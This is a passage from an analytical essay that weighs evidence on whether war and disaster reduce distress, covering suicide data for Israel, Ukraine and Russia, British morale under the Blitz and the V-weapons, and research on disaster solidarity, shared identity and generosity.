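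The army's yearly counts also leave out soldiers who die by suicide after leaving active service. *Suicides among Israeli soldiers reach highest level in 16 years* (2026) reports another 17 such deaths in 2026 among people who had served during the Gaza war. The army thought a link with their service was highly likely in ten of those cases, according to Federalna.

Combat soldiers made up 78 percent of the Israeli army's suicides in 2024, a sharp increase in their share, as Israel National News reported from a study by parliament's research centre. These soldiers depend on one another for their lives and have an urgent task, so they should be among the people least at risk in a country at war if common fate and joint work were enough to prevent suicide. More soldiers were in combat that year, which would raise the share by itself. What they saw and did there may also have harmed them more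 than comradeship could help.

Yaron Edel, who co-founded an organization for people with PTSD, told The Media Line's *After the Battlefield* (2025) that when the war ends, "the sense of unity and purpose will end too", and that suicidal thoughts will then grow stronger. They may, but lost unity need not be the cause. Soldiers' suicides were already rising during the war, and PTSD can lead to suicide years after combat, whether or not the person misses the war.

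### Distress and mattering among Palestinians

The war killed far more people in Gaza than in Israel. *Traumatic events and psychological wellbeing among Palestinians* (Bdier, Mahamid and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 610 adults in Gaza and the West Bank, conducted in April 2024, six months after the war began. The questionnaire included a scale of mattering, the feeling of being important to other people, with items such as how much respondents would be missed if they went away. Mattering is close to a sense of purpose, though a person can be loved and still think nothing she does makes a difference.

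People who had been through more traumatic events felt that they mattered less (a correlation of −0.17) and reported less post-traumatic growth (−0.19) and lower well-being (−0.22). These correlations are weak, and differences in trauma account for about 3 percent of the variation in mattering. But if more exposure to danger gave people a stronger sense that they mattered, we would expect a positive correlation between trauma and mattering.

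The respondents were online volunteers, and about 90 percent had a university degree. People who had lost their homes or had no electricity were probably much less likely to take part. The trauma questionnaire asked about events at any time of life, including car accidents, so the results are not specific to the war. On average the respondents scored high on mattering and growth, but without an earlier survey we can't tell from those scores what the war changed.

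Bdier and colleagues conclude that mattering and growth soften the effects of trauma. They found that people who felt they mattered had higher well-being, but this might be equally true in peacetime. To show that mattering softens the effects of trauma, they would have had to test whether trauma did less damage to people who felt they mattered than to people who did not.

Much less is known about how many Palestinians have died by suicide during the war. The survey did not cover deaths, and a reliable count would be especially hard to make in Gaza, where hospitals and registries were barely working. We can't assume that the Israeli pattern held there too.

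### Ukraine before and after the full-scale invasion

In 2014 Russia occupied Crimea, and war began in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Mykhailychenko and Biliakov (2024), in *The Impact of Military Events as a Social Stress Factor on the Suicide Mortality Rate*, report that Ukraine's suicide rate fell from 20.6 per 100,000 in 2013 to 17.6 in 2014 and was 17.7 in 2015. They take the lower rates as evidence that Ukrainian society was resilient.

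The 2014 rate of 17.6 suicides per 100,000 people appears to be too low. Opendatabot's *Over that time, more than 130,000 people have died* (2021) gives 9,367 suicides for 2013 and 7,970 for 2014. A rate of 17.6 would imply a 2014 population of about 45.3 million, almost the same as in 2013, although the 2014 figures are supposed to leave out Crimea and its roughly two million people. WHO's *Inter-country Comparison of Mortality for Selected Cause of Death* (2016) divides the same 7,970 deaths by 42.8 million people and gets 18.6. Using 18.6, the rate falls by 10 percent in 2014 instead of 15, and keeps falling in 2015.

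Missing records from the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Ukraine no longer controlled may also explain some of the remaining fall. Suicide had been declining in Ukraine since at least 2005, although the rate stayed near 20 from 2010 to 2013. It then fell to 14.9 by 2018. As in wartime Scotland, the earlier decline makes it hard to isolate the war's effect.

The full-scale invasion of February 2022 was far more destructive. In *Mental Health of Residents of Ukraine Exposed to the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined seven national surveys from 2015 to 2022, with a total of 14,140 respondents. The share who said they had lived "in a state close to suicide" during the year rose from 0.55 percent in December 2021 to 1.70 percent in July 2022. The share who said they had felt helpless rose from 6.55 to 17.10 percent.

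Each survey had only about 2,000 respondents, so the rise in suicidal thoughts is from roughly 11 people to 34. Chance would not normally produce a rise that large, but it could explain the smaller rise measured from December 2019, when the share was 1.03 percent, or about 21 people. The rise in helplessness is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of answers.

An and colleagues also compared regions with severe war damage to regions with moderate damage. Suicidal thoughts were similarly common in both before the invasion, but afterward they increased by 2.2 percentage points more in the severely damaged regions. Several survey locations were bombed during interviewing in July 2022, and suicidal thoughts were 2.8 points more common among people interviewed after the bombing than among those interviewed before. If danger protected people from despair, both differences should have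 been in the opposite direction.

Work may be part of the explanation. Job losses were 9.7 points higher in the severely damaged regions. The world wars created jobs in the United States and Britain, which probably helped lower suicide there, whereas the invasion destroyed workplaces across much of Ukraine.

Estimates of how common suicidal thoughts are depend heavily on the question asked. Reznik, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health and well-being among Ukrainian female university students*, asked 3,467 students about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 29.6 percent reported them. The students were volunteers whom other students had recruited, so they do not represent young Ukrainian women in general. Their depression and fear of war were lower in 2023 than in 2022 and then rose in 2024. Reznik and colleagues suggest that many had hoped for a successful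 counteroffensive in 2023 and were disappointed. The country was under attack throughout, so the students' expectations may have affected their mood more than the danger itself did.

NGL.media's *The price of invincibility* (2026) compared data from Ukraine's Health Ministry for 2020 and 2025 and found that new diagnoses of PTSD had risen sevenfold and those of mood disorders threefold. Better diagnosis and less stigma may account for some of this. Over the same period, new diagnoses of disorders caused by alcohol and drugs fell by almost two thirds. A drop in drinking might have lowered the suicide rate, as it may have done in Sweden during the First World War. But a psychologist interviewed by NGL.media doubted that Ukrainians were drinking less and thought that people with alcohol or drug problems were slow to seek care.

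It is not known whether suicides among Ukrainians have risen or fallen since 2022. *Statistical model of the dynamics of suicides in ukraine* (Khaustova and Omelyanovich, 2024) analyses an official series that ends in 2021, and no national count for later years seems to be public. Prosecutors said in October 2025 that suicides and attempts among minors had risen by 17 percent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Suicides, suicide attempts among children increase by 17%* (2025). Because they counted the two together, deaths could have fallen while attempts rose. The data on soldiers are also poor. BBC's *How suicide became the hidden toll of the war in Ukraine* reports that the chief military prosecutor counted 554 suicides among serving troops in the first four years after 2014, a number the Defence Ministry never confirmed.

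Without those deaths, Ukraine since 2022 can't serve as an example of suicidal thoughts rising while suicide fell. The early years of the war come closer to being one. The University of Turku's *Increased risk for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adolescents* describes a study of that period in which one in three adolescents in a war-affected region reported suicidal thoughts or attempts, a higher risk than among those not exposed to the war. Recorded suicides nationwide were falling then, so the national rate did not reflect these adolescents' distress.

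### A fall in northwestern Russia

Suicides also fell in parts of Russia, the invading country. *Suicide Mortality in the Regions of the Northwestern Federal District in the Post-Pandemic Period* (Rozanov, Semenova and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for ten regions. Between 2022 and 2023, suicides dropped from 314 to 176 in St Petersburg, from 242 to 171 in the surrounding Leningrad Region, and from 46 to 23 in Karelia.

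Rozanov and colleagues cite Durkheim and suggest that the war had made Russian society more cohesive. They support this with a poll from December 2023 in which 53 percent of Russians felt optimistic, 15 points more than a year earlier. Polls are weak evidence in a country where people can go to prison for criticizing the war. Suicides in the other seven regions combined rose from 725 to 761, and in Vologda they rose from 61 to 88. These increases, especially the one in Vologda, are hard to reconcile with greater national unity.

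The counts for 2022, which Rozanov and colleagues discuss less, fit a national explanation better. Suicides fell in nine of the ten regions that year, the first of the invasion, and by 18 percent overall. Few people in northwestern Russia were under attack at the time, so if the war lowered suicide there, it did so without putting most of them in danger.

Rozanov and colleagues think the war economy was probably the strongest influence on suicide rates. Russian unemployment averaged 3.2 percent in 2023, the lowest on record, and employers were short of workers. In St Petersburg and the Leningrad Region, the clearest falls in suicide were among men over 40, who could find work more easily than before and were less likely than younger men to be sent to the front.

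## British civilians under bombing, 1940 to 1945

German aircraft bombed London almost every night from 7 September 1940 to 10 May 1941, and attacked many other British cities. The British call this the Blitz, and many remember it as a time when danger brought the whole country together. Before the war, the government had expected bombing to do the opposite. It left detailed records of its predictions and of what happened, so we can check the two views against each other.

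### What planners and psychiatrists expected

In *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss traces the official casualty predictions to the German air raids of 1917–18, which had caused about fifty casualties per ton of bombs. Officials multiplied that number by growing estimates of the tonnage the German air force could drop. By 1937 they were assuming that a sixty-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

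In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists from the London teaching hospitals advised that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in six months. The psychiatrists reasoned that soldiers had training, discipline and a unit to belong to, while civilians would face the bombs alone and behave like frightened children. The London police asked for 17,000 regular troops to control the crowds they expected to flee the capital.

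The surgeon Wilfred Trotter had made a similar argument in 1919, as the historian Edgar Jones recounts in *Air raids and the crowd* (2016). Trotter thought that civilians in prolonged danger would turn into a mob because they lacked the bonds of an army. As a remedy, he suggested giving them roles and reducing the segregation of the classes.

### What the hospitals recorded

Psychiatrists had predicted that bombing would cause three mental casualties for every physical one. Ministry of Health figures in *Half the Battle* (Mackay, 2002) show that people with nervous shock made up 5 percent of air-raid casualties, or about one for every nineteen physical casualties. Most recovered within two weeks. The same figures show that by December 1940, after about three months of raids, special psychiatric hospitals had admitted 25 civilians in London and three in the rest of England for neuroses caused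 by bombing.

Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain*, another chapter of his history, that fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids, and that suicide fell among women. Convictions for drunkenness dropped from 51,012 in 1939 to 38,680 in 1941. He knew that such figures depend partly on the decisions of the people who produce them. When the number of boys for whom magistrates ordered corporal punishment rose from 58 in 1939 to 531 in 1941, he suspected that adults had become harsher. Drunkenness convictions may have fallen because people drank less, or because the police had more urgent things to do.

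Attendance at work is better evidence that people kept going. Government researchers found that damage to a worker's house was the only important influence on absence for personal reasons. People whose homes became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days on average. Thousands of people walked or rode out of the cities each evening to sleep in the countryside. Officials called this trekking and regarded it as a sign of collapse, but trekkers missed no more work than people who slept at home, unless their houses were badly damaged.

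Bed-wetting was the most common sign of psychological disturbance, and Titmuss attributes it mainly to evacuated children being separated from their families. The children were safer from bombs in the countryside, but many were unhappy there.

In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) checked the official account against wartime assessments and medical literature. They found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness had risen appreciably. They think this was partly because civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. An army doctor could send a soldier with shell shock away from the front, but a London clerk in a London hospital could still be bombed. They also think planners had underestimated how well people would adapt, and that the war gave many civilians a constructive part to play.

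### What the records could have missed

Jones and colleagues leave open whether distress appeared as physical illness, such as indigestion without an ulcer, or "effort syndrome", in which people have palpitations and breathlessness but no heart disease. Doctors would not have counted these patients as psychiatric casualties. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the research organization Mass-Observation, argued in 1941 that many traumatized people went to bed and stayed there. Felix Brown, a psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital in London, saw more patients with unexplained symptoms and no history of mental illness, although he thought genuine psychiatric casualties were much rarer than expected.

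Ulcers provide firmer evidence. Titmuss cites a study that found a relationship between bombing and the number of perforated ulcers. A perforated ulcer is an emergency, so few patients could have hidden one at home, and doctors were unlikely to mistake it for nerves. Bombing apparently put people under severe strain even if very few saw a psychiatrist.

The psychoanalyst Edward Glover thought the wartime reports on neurosis were "quite valueless", as Croft (2016) recounts in *Rethinking civilian neuroses in the Second World War*, because doctors had not used uniform diagnoses, checked patients' psychiatric histories, measured how bad their experiences had been or allowed properly for changes in the population. For example, Greater London's civilian population fell by about 12 percent between mid-1940 and mid-1941, so its clinics would have seen about 12 percent fewer patients even if the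 rate of illness had stayed the same, and fewer still if the most anxious people were the most likely to leave.

The best-known wartime survey, by the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis, found no significant increase in psychiatric illness. But the government had commissioned it to convince the United States that Britain had not lost its resolve. Lewis may still be right, but the survey's purpose is a reason to want other evidence.

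In her thesis, *War Neurosis and Civilian Mental Health in Britain*, Croft argues that deciding what counted as war neurosis was a political judgement as well as a medical one, because officials wanted to limit what the war would cost. For example, a 1939 law allowed compensation for shock only if it had a physical cause. Burney's *War on fear* (2012) describes a railway guard who received no compensation because the nearest bomb had fallen 350 yards away.

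The anatomist Solly Zuckerman expected the Ministry of Pensions to object to any study of neurosis, so when he planned a survey of Hull and Birmingham in 1941, he presented it as a study of behaviour. His team interviewed about 900 people in Hull, mainly dock workers, and asked about physical symptoms and changes in habits such as sleep and drinking, but not about how frightened they had been. Zuckerman concluded that morale had not broken down in either city. His method was reasonably good at finding people who had stopped coping, but it could easily miss people who were terrified and went to work anyway.

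Croft argues that a single story of national resilience hides the many different ways people reacted. She does not claim that officials concealed a large number of psychiatric casualties. The hospital figures are strong evidence against the mass breakdown that psychiatrists had predicted, since millions of cases would have been hard to miss under any definition. But they are much too weak to show that bombing improved people's mental health.

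### Was the country united?

Historians mostly accepted the heroic picture of the Blitz until 1969, when Angus Calder's *The People's War* described looting, strikes, hostility to refugees and panic after big raids. Calder still thought morale had held. In *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991) he paid more attention to how official sources had promoted an optimistic picture, and wrote of fear and paranoia "bordering on panic" in 1940. Clive Ponting went further and attributed the "Blitz spirit" more to propaganda and censorship than to anything people felt. Mackay objects that Ponting collected every unfavourable fragment he could find and left out the surge in volunteering.

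Some of the panic is well documented. After the raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940, Mass-Observation's staff saw people scream, tremble and faint in the street, and others fight to get into cars they thought would take them to the country. The staff reported more hysteria there than they had seen in all other areas combined over the previous two months, and described an overwhelming feeling of helplessness.

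The extent of looting is harder to establish. A Mass-Observation investigator who joined a demolition squad undercover reported that his workmates looted and told him other squads did too. In Portsmouth the council asked for soldiers to deter looters, which infuriated residents, and the soldiers reported no looting.

Resentment often followed existing divisions. The evacuation of 1939 had sent poor families from the cities into middle-class homes, where hosts and guests frequently disliked each other. The historian Steven Fielding thinks comradeship in the Blitz was stronger within classes than between them. In an undated paper on morale, the Ministry of Information listed unequal distribution, waste and profiteering as the main grievances when there was no bombing. People also blamed the authorities, with some reason. In *Social Problems in Britain*, the historian Juliet Gardiner explains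 that officials had prepared for huge numbers of dead but not for all the people who lost their homes. She adds that places like Stepney, in London's East End, coped very badly at first.

In the East End, some people accused Jews of taking more than their share of shelter space. Mass-Observation noted that the raids had inflamed existing antagonisms by forcing Jews and their neighbours together in crowded shelters. The hostility had begun to decline by October 1940 but was still well above its prewar level. Everyone in those shelters plainly faced the same danger, but that did not by itself give them a shared identity.

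The famous scenes in London's Underground stations involved a small share of the city's population. In November 1940, about 4 percent of Londoners slept there, 9 percent used other communal shelters, and about 60 percent stayed at home.

Mackay concludes that the traditional picture is exaggerated but broadly true. Reports of panic were few, and the panic usually passed within days. Mass-Observation may have exaggerated the panic, since the government was paying it to monitor morale and would have had less reason to do so if morale were obviously sound. In its surveys, no more than one person in twelve ever wanted a negotiated peace or some other immediate end to the war.

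This account of how people behaved is convincing, but we learn less from it about what they felt, because interviewers noticed that some people were ashamed to admit to fear. Officials also came to judge "morale" by whether people carried on, which differs from feeling a sense of purpose, since people can carry on because they see no alternative.

### Danger, work and the odds of survival

Good morale under bombing could have come from the danger itself, from the useful work the war gave people, or from the fact that most of them could expect to survive.

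Bombing killed 60,595 British civilians during the war, about a tenth of the number that planners had expected to die in sixty days. It killed 0.3 percent of the population in London and 0.5 percent in Plymouth and Coventry. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues argue that people were resilient partly because German bombers could not concentrate their attacks over a wide area. Nobody knows how much more bombing people could have endured. Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal suggested that raids would have to be about five times heavier to stop a town from functioning, but Burney found that their drafts left the number blank.

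The low death rate can help explain why morale did not collapse, but not why anyone found life better than before the war, because Londoners had been much safer in 1938.

People seem to have been helped by what remained of ordinary life. The historians Brad Beaven and David Thoms compared three northern cities and found that morale recovered better in Liverpool, where most of the pubs, cinemas and transport in the centre survived, than in Manchester and Hull, where the raids badly damaged them. If danger itself raised morale, we would expect the best morale where the bombing was worst. The comparison and the scenes in Coventry are evidence against this, but reports gathered by Raymond Lee, the American military attaché, support it. He asked US consuls around Britain for their impressions, and they found the best spirit among workers in frequently bombed industrial districts.

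The years after May 1941 are more informative, because the bombing mostly stopped while the war went on. A Ministry of Information chart based on weekly reports shows morale rising after the victories at El Alamein and Stalingrad and falling after the loss of Crete, Singapore and Tobruk. It also fell in early 1944, when German bombers returned for a few months. Morale mainly followed the progress of the war, and there is no sign that it depended on bombing. Life without air raids could be dreary, though, and the diarist Frances Partridge wrote of sinking into apathy as the war dragged on.

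Some people enjoyed a little danger. In December 1940, after two explosive bombs and twenty incendiaries fell on a small area in a raid, one resident told Mass-Observation that an evening like that once a week would relieve the monotony. That sounds more like excitement than purpose. Another resident had also enjoyed the raid but would not have wanted one every night.

People may have found the prospect of bombing harder to bear than the bombing itself. About 1.44 million people left Greater London around the outbreak of war in 1939, before any bombing, and 914,000 left in the year that included the Blitz. Titmuss suggests that imagined danger is lonely and gives people nothing to do, whereas real raids let them act and cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because some of the most frightened people had already left by 1940.

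His main explanation for the absence of mass neurosis is that the war gave people useful work and an active part in the community, though he wrote that this could not yet be asserted. Many people had spent years unemployed in the 1930s and felt ashamed of it. There was no shame in losing a home to a bomb, and there was plenty to do. Four-fifths of civil defence workers, including wardens, rescue workers and ambulance drivers, were part-time volunteers. Ethel Singleton, who had not wanted to leave her shop job, spent five years welding aircraft fuel tanks and later said it had felt good to do something worthwhile.

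Small tasks may also have helped. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 29 August describes people as calmer and more cheerful once they had fitted out their shelters for sleeping. But no researcher seems to have compared wardens with similar neighbours who had no duties, and volunteers may be steadier to begin with. The work could also be exhausting. A Portsmouth man described working all day, serving in the Home Guard until four in the morning, and starting work again at six.

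On balance, the evidence suggests that good morale came more from useful work than from danger, and that the low death rate allowed it to last. The effects of work and danger are hard to separate completely, because a warden's job mattered only while there were raids. But useful work does not require a war, and neither does full employment, which probably helped lower wartime suicide.

### The flying bombs and rockets

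In June 1944, a week after Allied troops landed in Normandy, Germany began attacking London with the V1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying explosives. Many people had thought the war was almost won. The attack is therefore a rough test of what happens when danger returns to people who believed it was nearly over.

The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* for 6 July 1944 was secret, so it did not have to reassure the public. It reported that confidence in victory was high throughout the country, but that Londoners' spirits were lower than at any time in the previous two years. Many thought the flying bombs were worse than the Blitz because they were uncanny and hardly ever stopped. More people were sleeping in shelters than in 1940, and some refused to come out at all. A few attempts to leave the city were "verging on panic". Londoners were also angry at official suggestions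 that their morale was unaffected, which they knew to be untrue.

London was in no better spirits than the rest of the country, which counts against the idea that danger itself gave people purpose. The actual risk of death does not explain the city's mood very well either. The V-weapons, including the later V2 rockets, killed roughly 8,800 people, compared with about 43,700 killed in air raids in 1940 and 1941. But people believed the danger was much greater than it was. One rumour in London put the casualties from the flying bombs at 250,000.

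Civil defence workers seem to have coped better than most. They told the ministry that they had been ready for the emergency and preferred these incidents to those of the Blitz. Strain was most noticeable among women with children, people whose husbands were away, and the middle-aged and old. Having a job to do may have protected the civil defence workers, but they also had years of experience, and mothers had more to fear for.

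Londoners in 1944 were also tired after nearly five years of war, and the July report covers only the first weeks of the flying bomb attack. Early reports on the Blitz had been grim too, and many people were already adjusting to the new bombs. By early August the Ministry of Information found that spirits had risen slightly, even in London, where bombs were still falling, because American troops had broken through in France.

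Between 5 July and 7 September 1944, the government helped nearly a million people leave the threatened areas, according to Titmuss in *Evacuation*. It then closed the general scheme, and the first V2 rocket hit London the next day. *Flying Gas Mains*, a study of the rocket attacks, reports that people still expected the war in Europe to end within a week or two. It says morale dropped seriously in the following months, though not only because of the V-weapons. In November the Ministry of Information described most people as resigned to another winter of war.

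Even so, Londoners did not flee the rockets in large numbers, and many who had left came back. The number of evacuees in Britain fell from 1,040,000 at the end of September to 454,000 in March 1945, although the government had urged those from London to stay away. Titmuss thought they returned because they believed the war was ending and wanted to rejoin their families and get a good place in the queue for housing.

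## Cooperation in communities struck by disaster

The Second World War led Charles Fritz to his question about disasters and mental health. He lived in England from 1943 to 1946 as a US Army Air Forces captain, and in Bath he saw people cope remarkably well with danger and shortages. He then worked on the American survey of the bombing of Germany. Bombing had lowered morale there, but heavier bombing did not lower it proportionately more. In the early 1950s he helped run a project that sent trained interviewers to places where disaster had just struck.

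In his preface to *Disasters and Mental Health*, Fritz recalls that his questions seemed strange to readers in 1961, especially those who had never been through a large disaster. He expected many later readers to reject them too, because they believe that death, injury and deprivation must damage people and their communities.

### Why Fritz thought disasters could help

According to Junger's summary in *Tribe* (2016), Fritz theorized that modern society has broken the close bonds people used to live in, and that disasters temporarily restore those bonds. Survivors form what Fritz called a "community of sufferers". They face the same threat, so differences of class, income and race matter less, and people judge one another by what they are willing to do for the group. Fritz thought that most people find this deeply satisfying and that it can even relieve mental illness.

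He also thought disasters take people's minds off their other troubles. In an interview with DailyGood, the writer Rebecca Solnit quotes him as saying that they offer "a temporary liberation" from worries about the past and future. This relief does not require a community, since a man digging out a neighbour's cellar would forget his debts just as well if he were digging alone.

If disasters stopped, people could still look for close ties elsewhere. One veteran whom Junger quotes loved the army because, for the first time in their lives, the fifteen men on his gun were not living in a competitive society. People could remove that competition without a war. Relief from worrying about the past and future may be harder to reproduce, because it depends on an emergency that leaves no time for anything else.

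Fritz's evidence included an inventory he compiled at the University of Chicago in the 1950s of 144 studies of peacetime disasters. According to Scientific American, he concluded that people in disasters come together and give one another strength instead of becoming disorderly and helpless. Later research mostly supports this conclusion. Drury and colleagues cite several reviews that found panic is rare, although about 15 percent of people freeze in an emergency.

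The sociologist Samuel Henry Prince had described similar behaviour after a munitions ship exploded at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917. Matthewman and Uekusa recount that cafés gave away meals, pharmacists gave away supplies, and longshoremen risked their lives to sail other munitions ships to safety. Much of the generosity came from people who had been in no danger. Outside aid filled 1,700 railway cars and five steamers, so sympathy was apparently enough to make many people help.

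These studies are good evidence of what people do in the first days after a disaster, but much weaker evidence about mental health, because interviewers who arrive afterward cannot know how people felt the week before. Someone who seems calm and busy in a wrecked street may have been just as calm before the disaster, or may be about to break down.

### From common fate to help

Fritz's account does not fully explain why people in the same trouble help one another. Psychologists now explain it through shared identity. Each person has a personal identity and many group identities, such as supporter of a football club or resident of a city, and the situation affects which one matters most. When a train carriage fills with smoke, a commuter who has ignored everyone for an hour may start to think of herself as one of the passengers. She is then more likely to help the others and to expect help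 from them.

In the survey of earthquake and tsunami survivors in Chile, people who felt a common fate tended to identify more with other survivors, and those who identified more tended to help more. Common fate had no separate link to helping. Expecting others to help also mattered for practical work, which makes sense because tasks like clearing a landslide from a road take more than one person, whereas comforting a neighbour does not.

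Drury and colleagues cite similar findings from other disasters. In interviews with 21 survivors of events such as the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, most of those who identified strongly with the other people there said they had given help, compared with a minority of those who identified weakly. After earthquakes in Italy, surveys linked common fate to shared identity, and shared identity to the intention to help. However, intending to help is easier than helping, and 21 interviews are too few to support firm conclusions.

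Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi (2026) point out in *Manchester stands united* that the model mainly concerns people who were directly affected. They interviewed 18 residents of Greater Manchester about the bomb that killed 22 people at the end of a concert in 2017. None had been at the concert. The residents understood the attack through an older view of Manchester as a diverse and enduring city, and said this view had helped people cope together. A shared identity can therefore exist before a disaster and include people who were never in danger.

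Communities that already share an identity can also shut people out. Hart and colleagues cite research on the war in Kosovo, where communities gave less support to people who seemed to have broken communal norms, such as men who had failed to protect their families.

### Neighbours who already knew one another

Some of the best-known cases suggest that people with the fewest social ties gain the least from disasters. Fritz believed that disasters make up for missing ties, which would mean that these people should gain the most.

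During the Chicago heatwave of 1995, the death rate in North Lawndale was ten times as high as in neighbouring South Lawndale, although the two areas had the same weather and were similarly poor. Matthewman and Uekusa take their explanation from the sociologist Eric Klinenberg. North Lawndale had lost its industry, most of its shops and half its population. Residents were afraid of crime and had little reason to go out, so many stayed in hot apartments. In South Lawndale, old people walked along busy streets to air-conditioned shops, where others could keep an eye on them. The heat did not create a community where there had been none. A heatwave may be an unusually poor test of Fritz's theory, though, because the danger is hard to see and people often face it alone indoors.

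Behavioral Scientist's *When Everything Falls Apart, Can Communities Come Together?* describes the political scientist Daniel Aldrich's research on the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Aldrich noticed that some of the largest waves had killed hardly anyone, while much smaller ones had killed nearly a tenth of the people in other places. He concluded that the strength of a community's social ties predicted both its death rate and its recovery.

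In a study of 38 landslides, neighbours found 77 percent of the people rescued. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, neighbours carried out nearly all the rescues, because they knew where in the rubble people had been sleeping. A woman who digs out the family next door has good reason to feel that her help matters, but she knows where to dig because she knew the family before the earthquake. Aldrich wants cities to invest in parks, libraries and cafés, where people can get to know one another without a disaster.

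### Generosity before and after a disaster

People may help more after a disaster simply because more of their neighbours need help. To test whether people have become more generous, economists give them real money to share. In a dictator game, one participant receives a sum and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.

Researchers rarely have results from before a disaster, but they do for Cyclone Pam, which struck Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, in 2015. *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress* reports experiments in which the same 164 people played four versions of the game before and after the cyclone. Afterward they were generally less generous, both to members of their own group and to outsiders, and they favoured their own group more when dividing money between the two. People with more property damage gave less, while those who had seen more of other people's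 distress gave more, to outsiders as well as to their own group.

A family without a roof needs money more than a family with one, so people who gave less had not necessarily become more selfish. But need alone doesn't easily explain why they also favoured their own group more.

Hoenow, Karki and Burger (2025), in *Natural Disaster Experience Does Not Affect Environmental Attitudes or Prosociality*, found a similar difference in Germany. Floods there in July 2021 killed at least 200 people and did about 30 billion euros of damage. The researchers used three national surveys from 2022, with 13,754 respondents from flooded and unflooded regions. They found no overall effect on generosity, measured by past donations and a dictator game, among other things. But people who had suffered damage themselves donated less to charity, while people in the same areas who had escaped damage reported donating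 more.

Flood victims who had received aid were also more inclined to return favours than victims who had received none. Aid may have given them a better opinion of other people, or people who tend to return favours may have had more friends to help them.

Germans donated about 655 million euros after the flood, the third-largest sum for any natural disaster in the country. This is compatible with the survey results, since people may give a great deal in July and return to their usual habits by spring. A comparison between flooded and unflooded regions would also miss an increase in generosity that occurred all over Germany.

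Results from other countries are just as mixed. Hoenow and colleagues cite studies that found more trust or cooperation after floods in Pakistan and a tsunami in Thailand, and others that found less after a flood in Cambodia and a tsunami in Sri Lanka. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the 2010 earthquake in Chile. The Vanuatu and German findings suggest one reason. If people become more generous when they see others suffer but less generous when they suffer large losses themselves, a disaster's average effect will depend on how many people are in each position.

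### Mixed neighbourhoods in Houston

Hurricane Harvey flooded much of Houston in August 2017 and caused about $125 billion of damage. Balán, Vallejo and Pinto used surveys from before and after the storm to compare neighbourhoods. Greater exposure to the storm was associated with more cooperation in less ethnically diverse neighbourhoods and less cooperation in more diverse ones. People affected by the storm were also generally more willing to support recovery policies that required a large tax increase, but less so if they lived in a diverse neighbourhood.

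Dislike between ethnic groups does not seem to explain this. The researchers asked residents to choose between imaginary partners for a neighbourhood flood association. People preferred partners who shared their political party or religion but showed little preference for their own race. In diverse neighbourhoods, they also preferred fellow members of civic groups such as Rotary.

Residents of diverse neighbourhoods may have had fewer connections with each other before the storm. They were already less likely to make plans with neighbours as it approached, although such planning was uncommon everywhere, at 12.7 percent on average. Diverse neighbourhoods may also have had more newcomers, who would know fewer people whatever the ethnic mix.

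Houston fits the idea that people who share a common fate help one another mainly where they see each other as "us". Danger alone did not create that feeling in Houston or in the crowded shelters of London's East End.

### Why solidarity fades

Fritz and the sociologist Allen Barton also wrote of a "therapeutic community", which *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* (1977) describes as a new social order that emerges after a disaster. The idea was that a stricken community has to adapt in order to return to normal. We would expect this new order to end once the community has recovered, and Matthewman and Uekusa conclude that the closeness people feel after disasters always appears to be temporary.

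A sense of shared identity can last longer than the emergency. In December 2015, Storm Eva flooded about 350 houses and 150 businesses in York, in northern England. The psychologist Evangelos Ntontis and his colleagues interviewed residents two months later, and even some whose homes had stayed dry felt they shared a common fate with the flood victims. In later work on a flooded community, the same researchers found that shared identity still affected how people coped between 8 and 21 months after the flood.

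Uneven losses can weaken survivors' sense of common fate. Suppose a river floods every house on a street in December. The couple at number 4 have good insurance and are home by April, while the tenants at number 9 spend another year in temporary rooms. The neighbours no longer have the same problems, so they feel less common fate, and the shared identity that grew out of it may weaken too.

Aid can make the differences worse. Hoenow and colleagues note that conflicts over scarce resources, or officials who embezzle aid, can leave victims disappointed in other people and less willing to help. Outsiders may also favour the victims they find most deserving. Matthewman and Uekusa recount that after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, a Vietnamese Catholic community received more favourable attention and more outside support than Black residents did. News outlets called many displaced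 Black residents "refugees", as if they were not Americans.

The return to routine also ends the relief from worry that Fritz described. Once people have insurance forms to fill in and children to get to school, they have to think about the past and future again.

The aftermath of a disaster can leave a community worse off than before. Bonanno and colleagues found that most of the evidence shows that the stress of disasters erodes personal relationships and people's sense of community. Guidance from New Zealand Civil Defence, based partly on twenty years of disasters in Australia, treats the loss of community as a threat to people's identity in its own right.

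Survivors can maintain some of their closeness by raising money and volunteering for victims of later disasters elsewhere, according to a study by Atsumi that Matthewman and Uekusa cite. This still depends on other people being in trouble, even if the volunteers themselves are safe.

### Toxic disasters

Long-lasting contamination often divides people. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the spill drove fishing families and businesses into bankruptcy. The town of Cordova then went through years of lawsuits and uncertainty. Columbia Gorge News reports that researchers documented conflict, declining trust and a shrinking population, and that some of these effects lasted for decades.

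Sociologists call such places "corrosive communities". Matthewman and Uekusa explain that people usually cannot blame one another for an earthquake, and everyone can see what it has destroyed. A toxin, by contrast, may be invisible, and its harm may take years to confirm. If two neighbours drink the same contaminated water but only one believes it is poisoned, they will have no sense of common fate. Nobody can say for certain when the danger is over. Residents may also spend years in court and feel that the institutions responsible for protecting them have failed.

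There are exceptions on both sides. Some contaminated communities have organized themselves and coped well. *Disaster at Buffalo Creek. Loss of communality at Buffalo Creek* describes flood survivors who lost their closeness when they had to leave familiar places and people. A disaster that scatters neighbours can leave them with no one to share their trouble with, even if its cause is plain.

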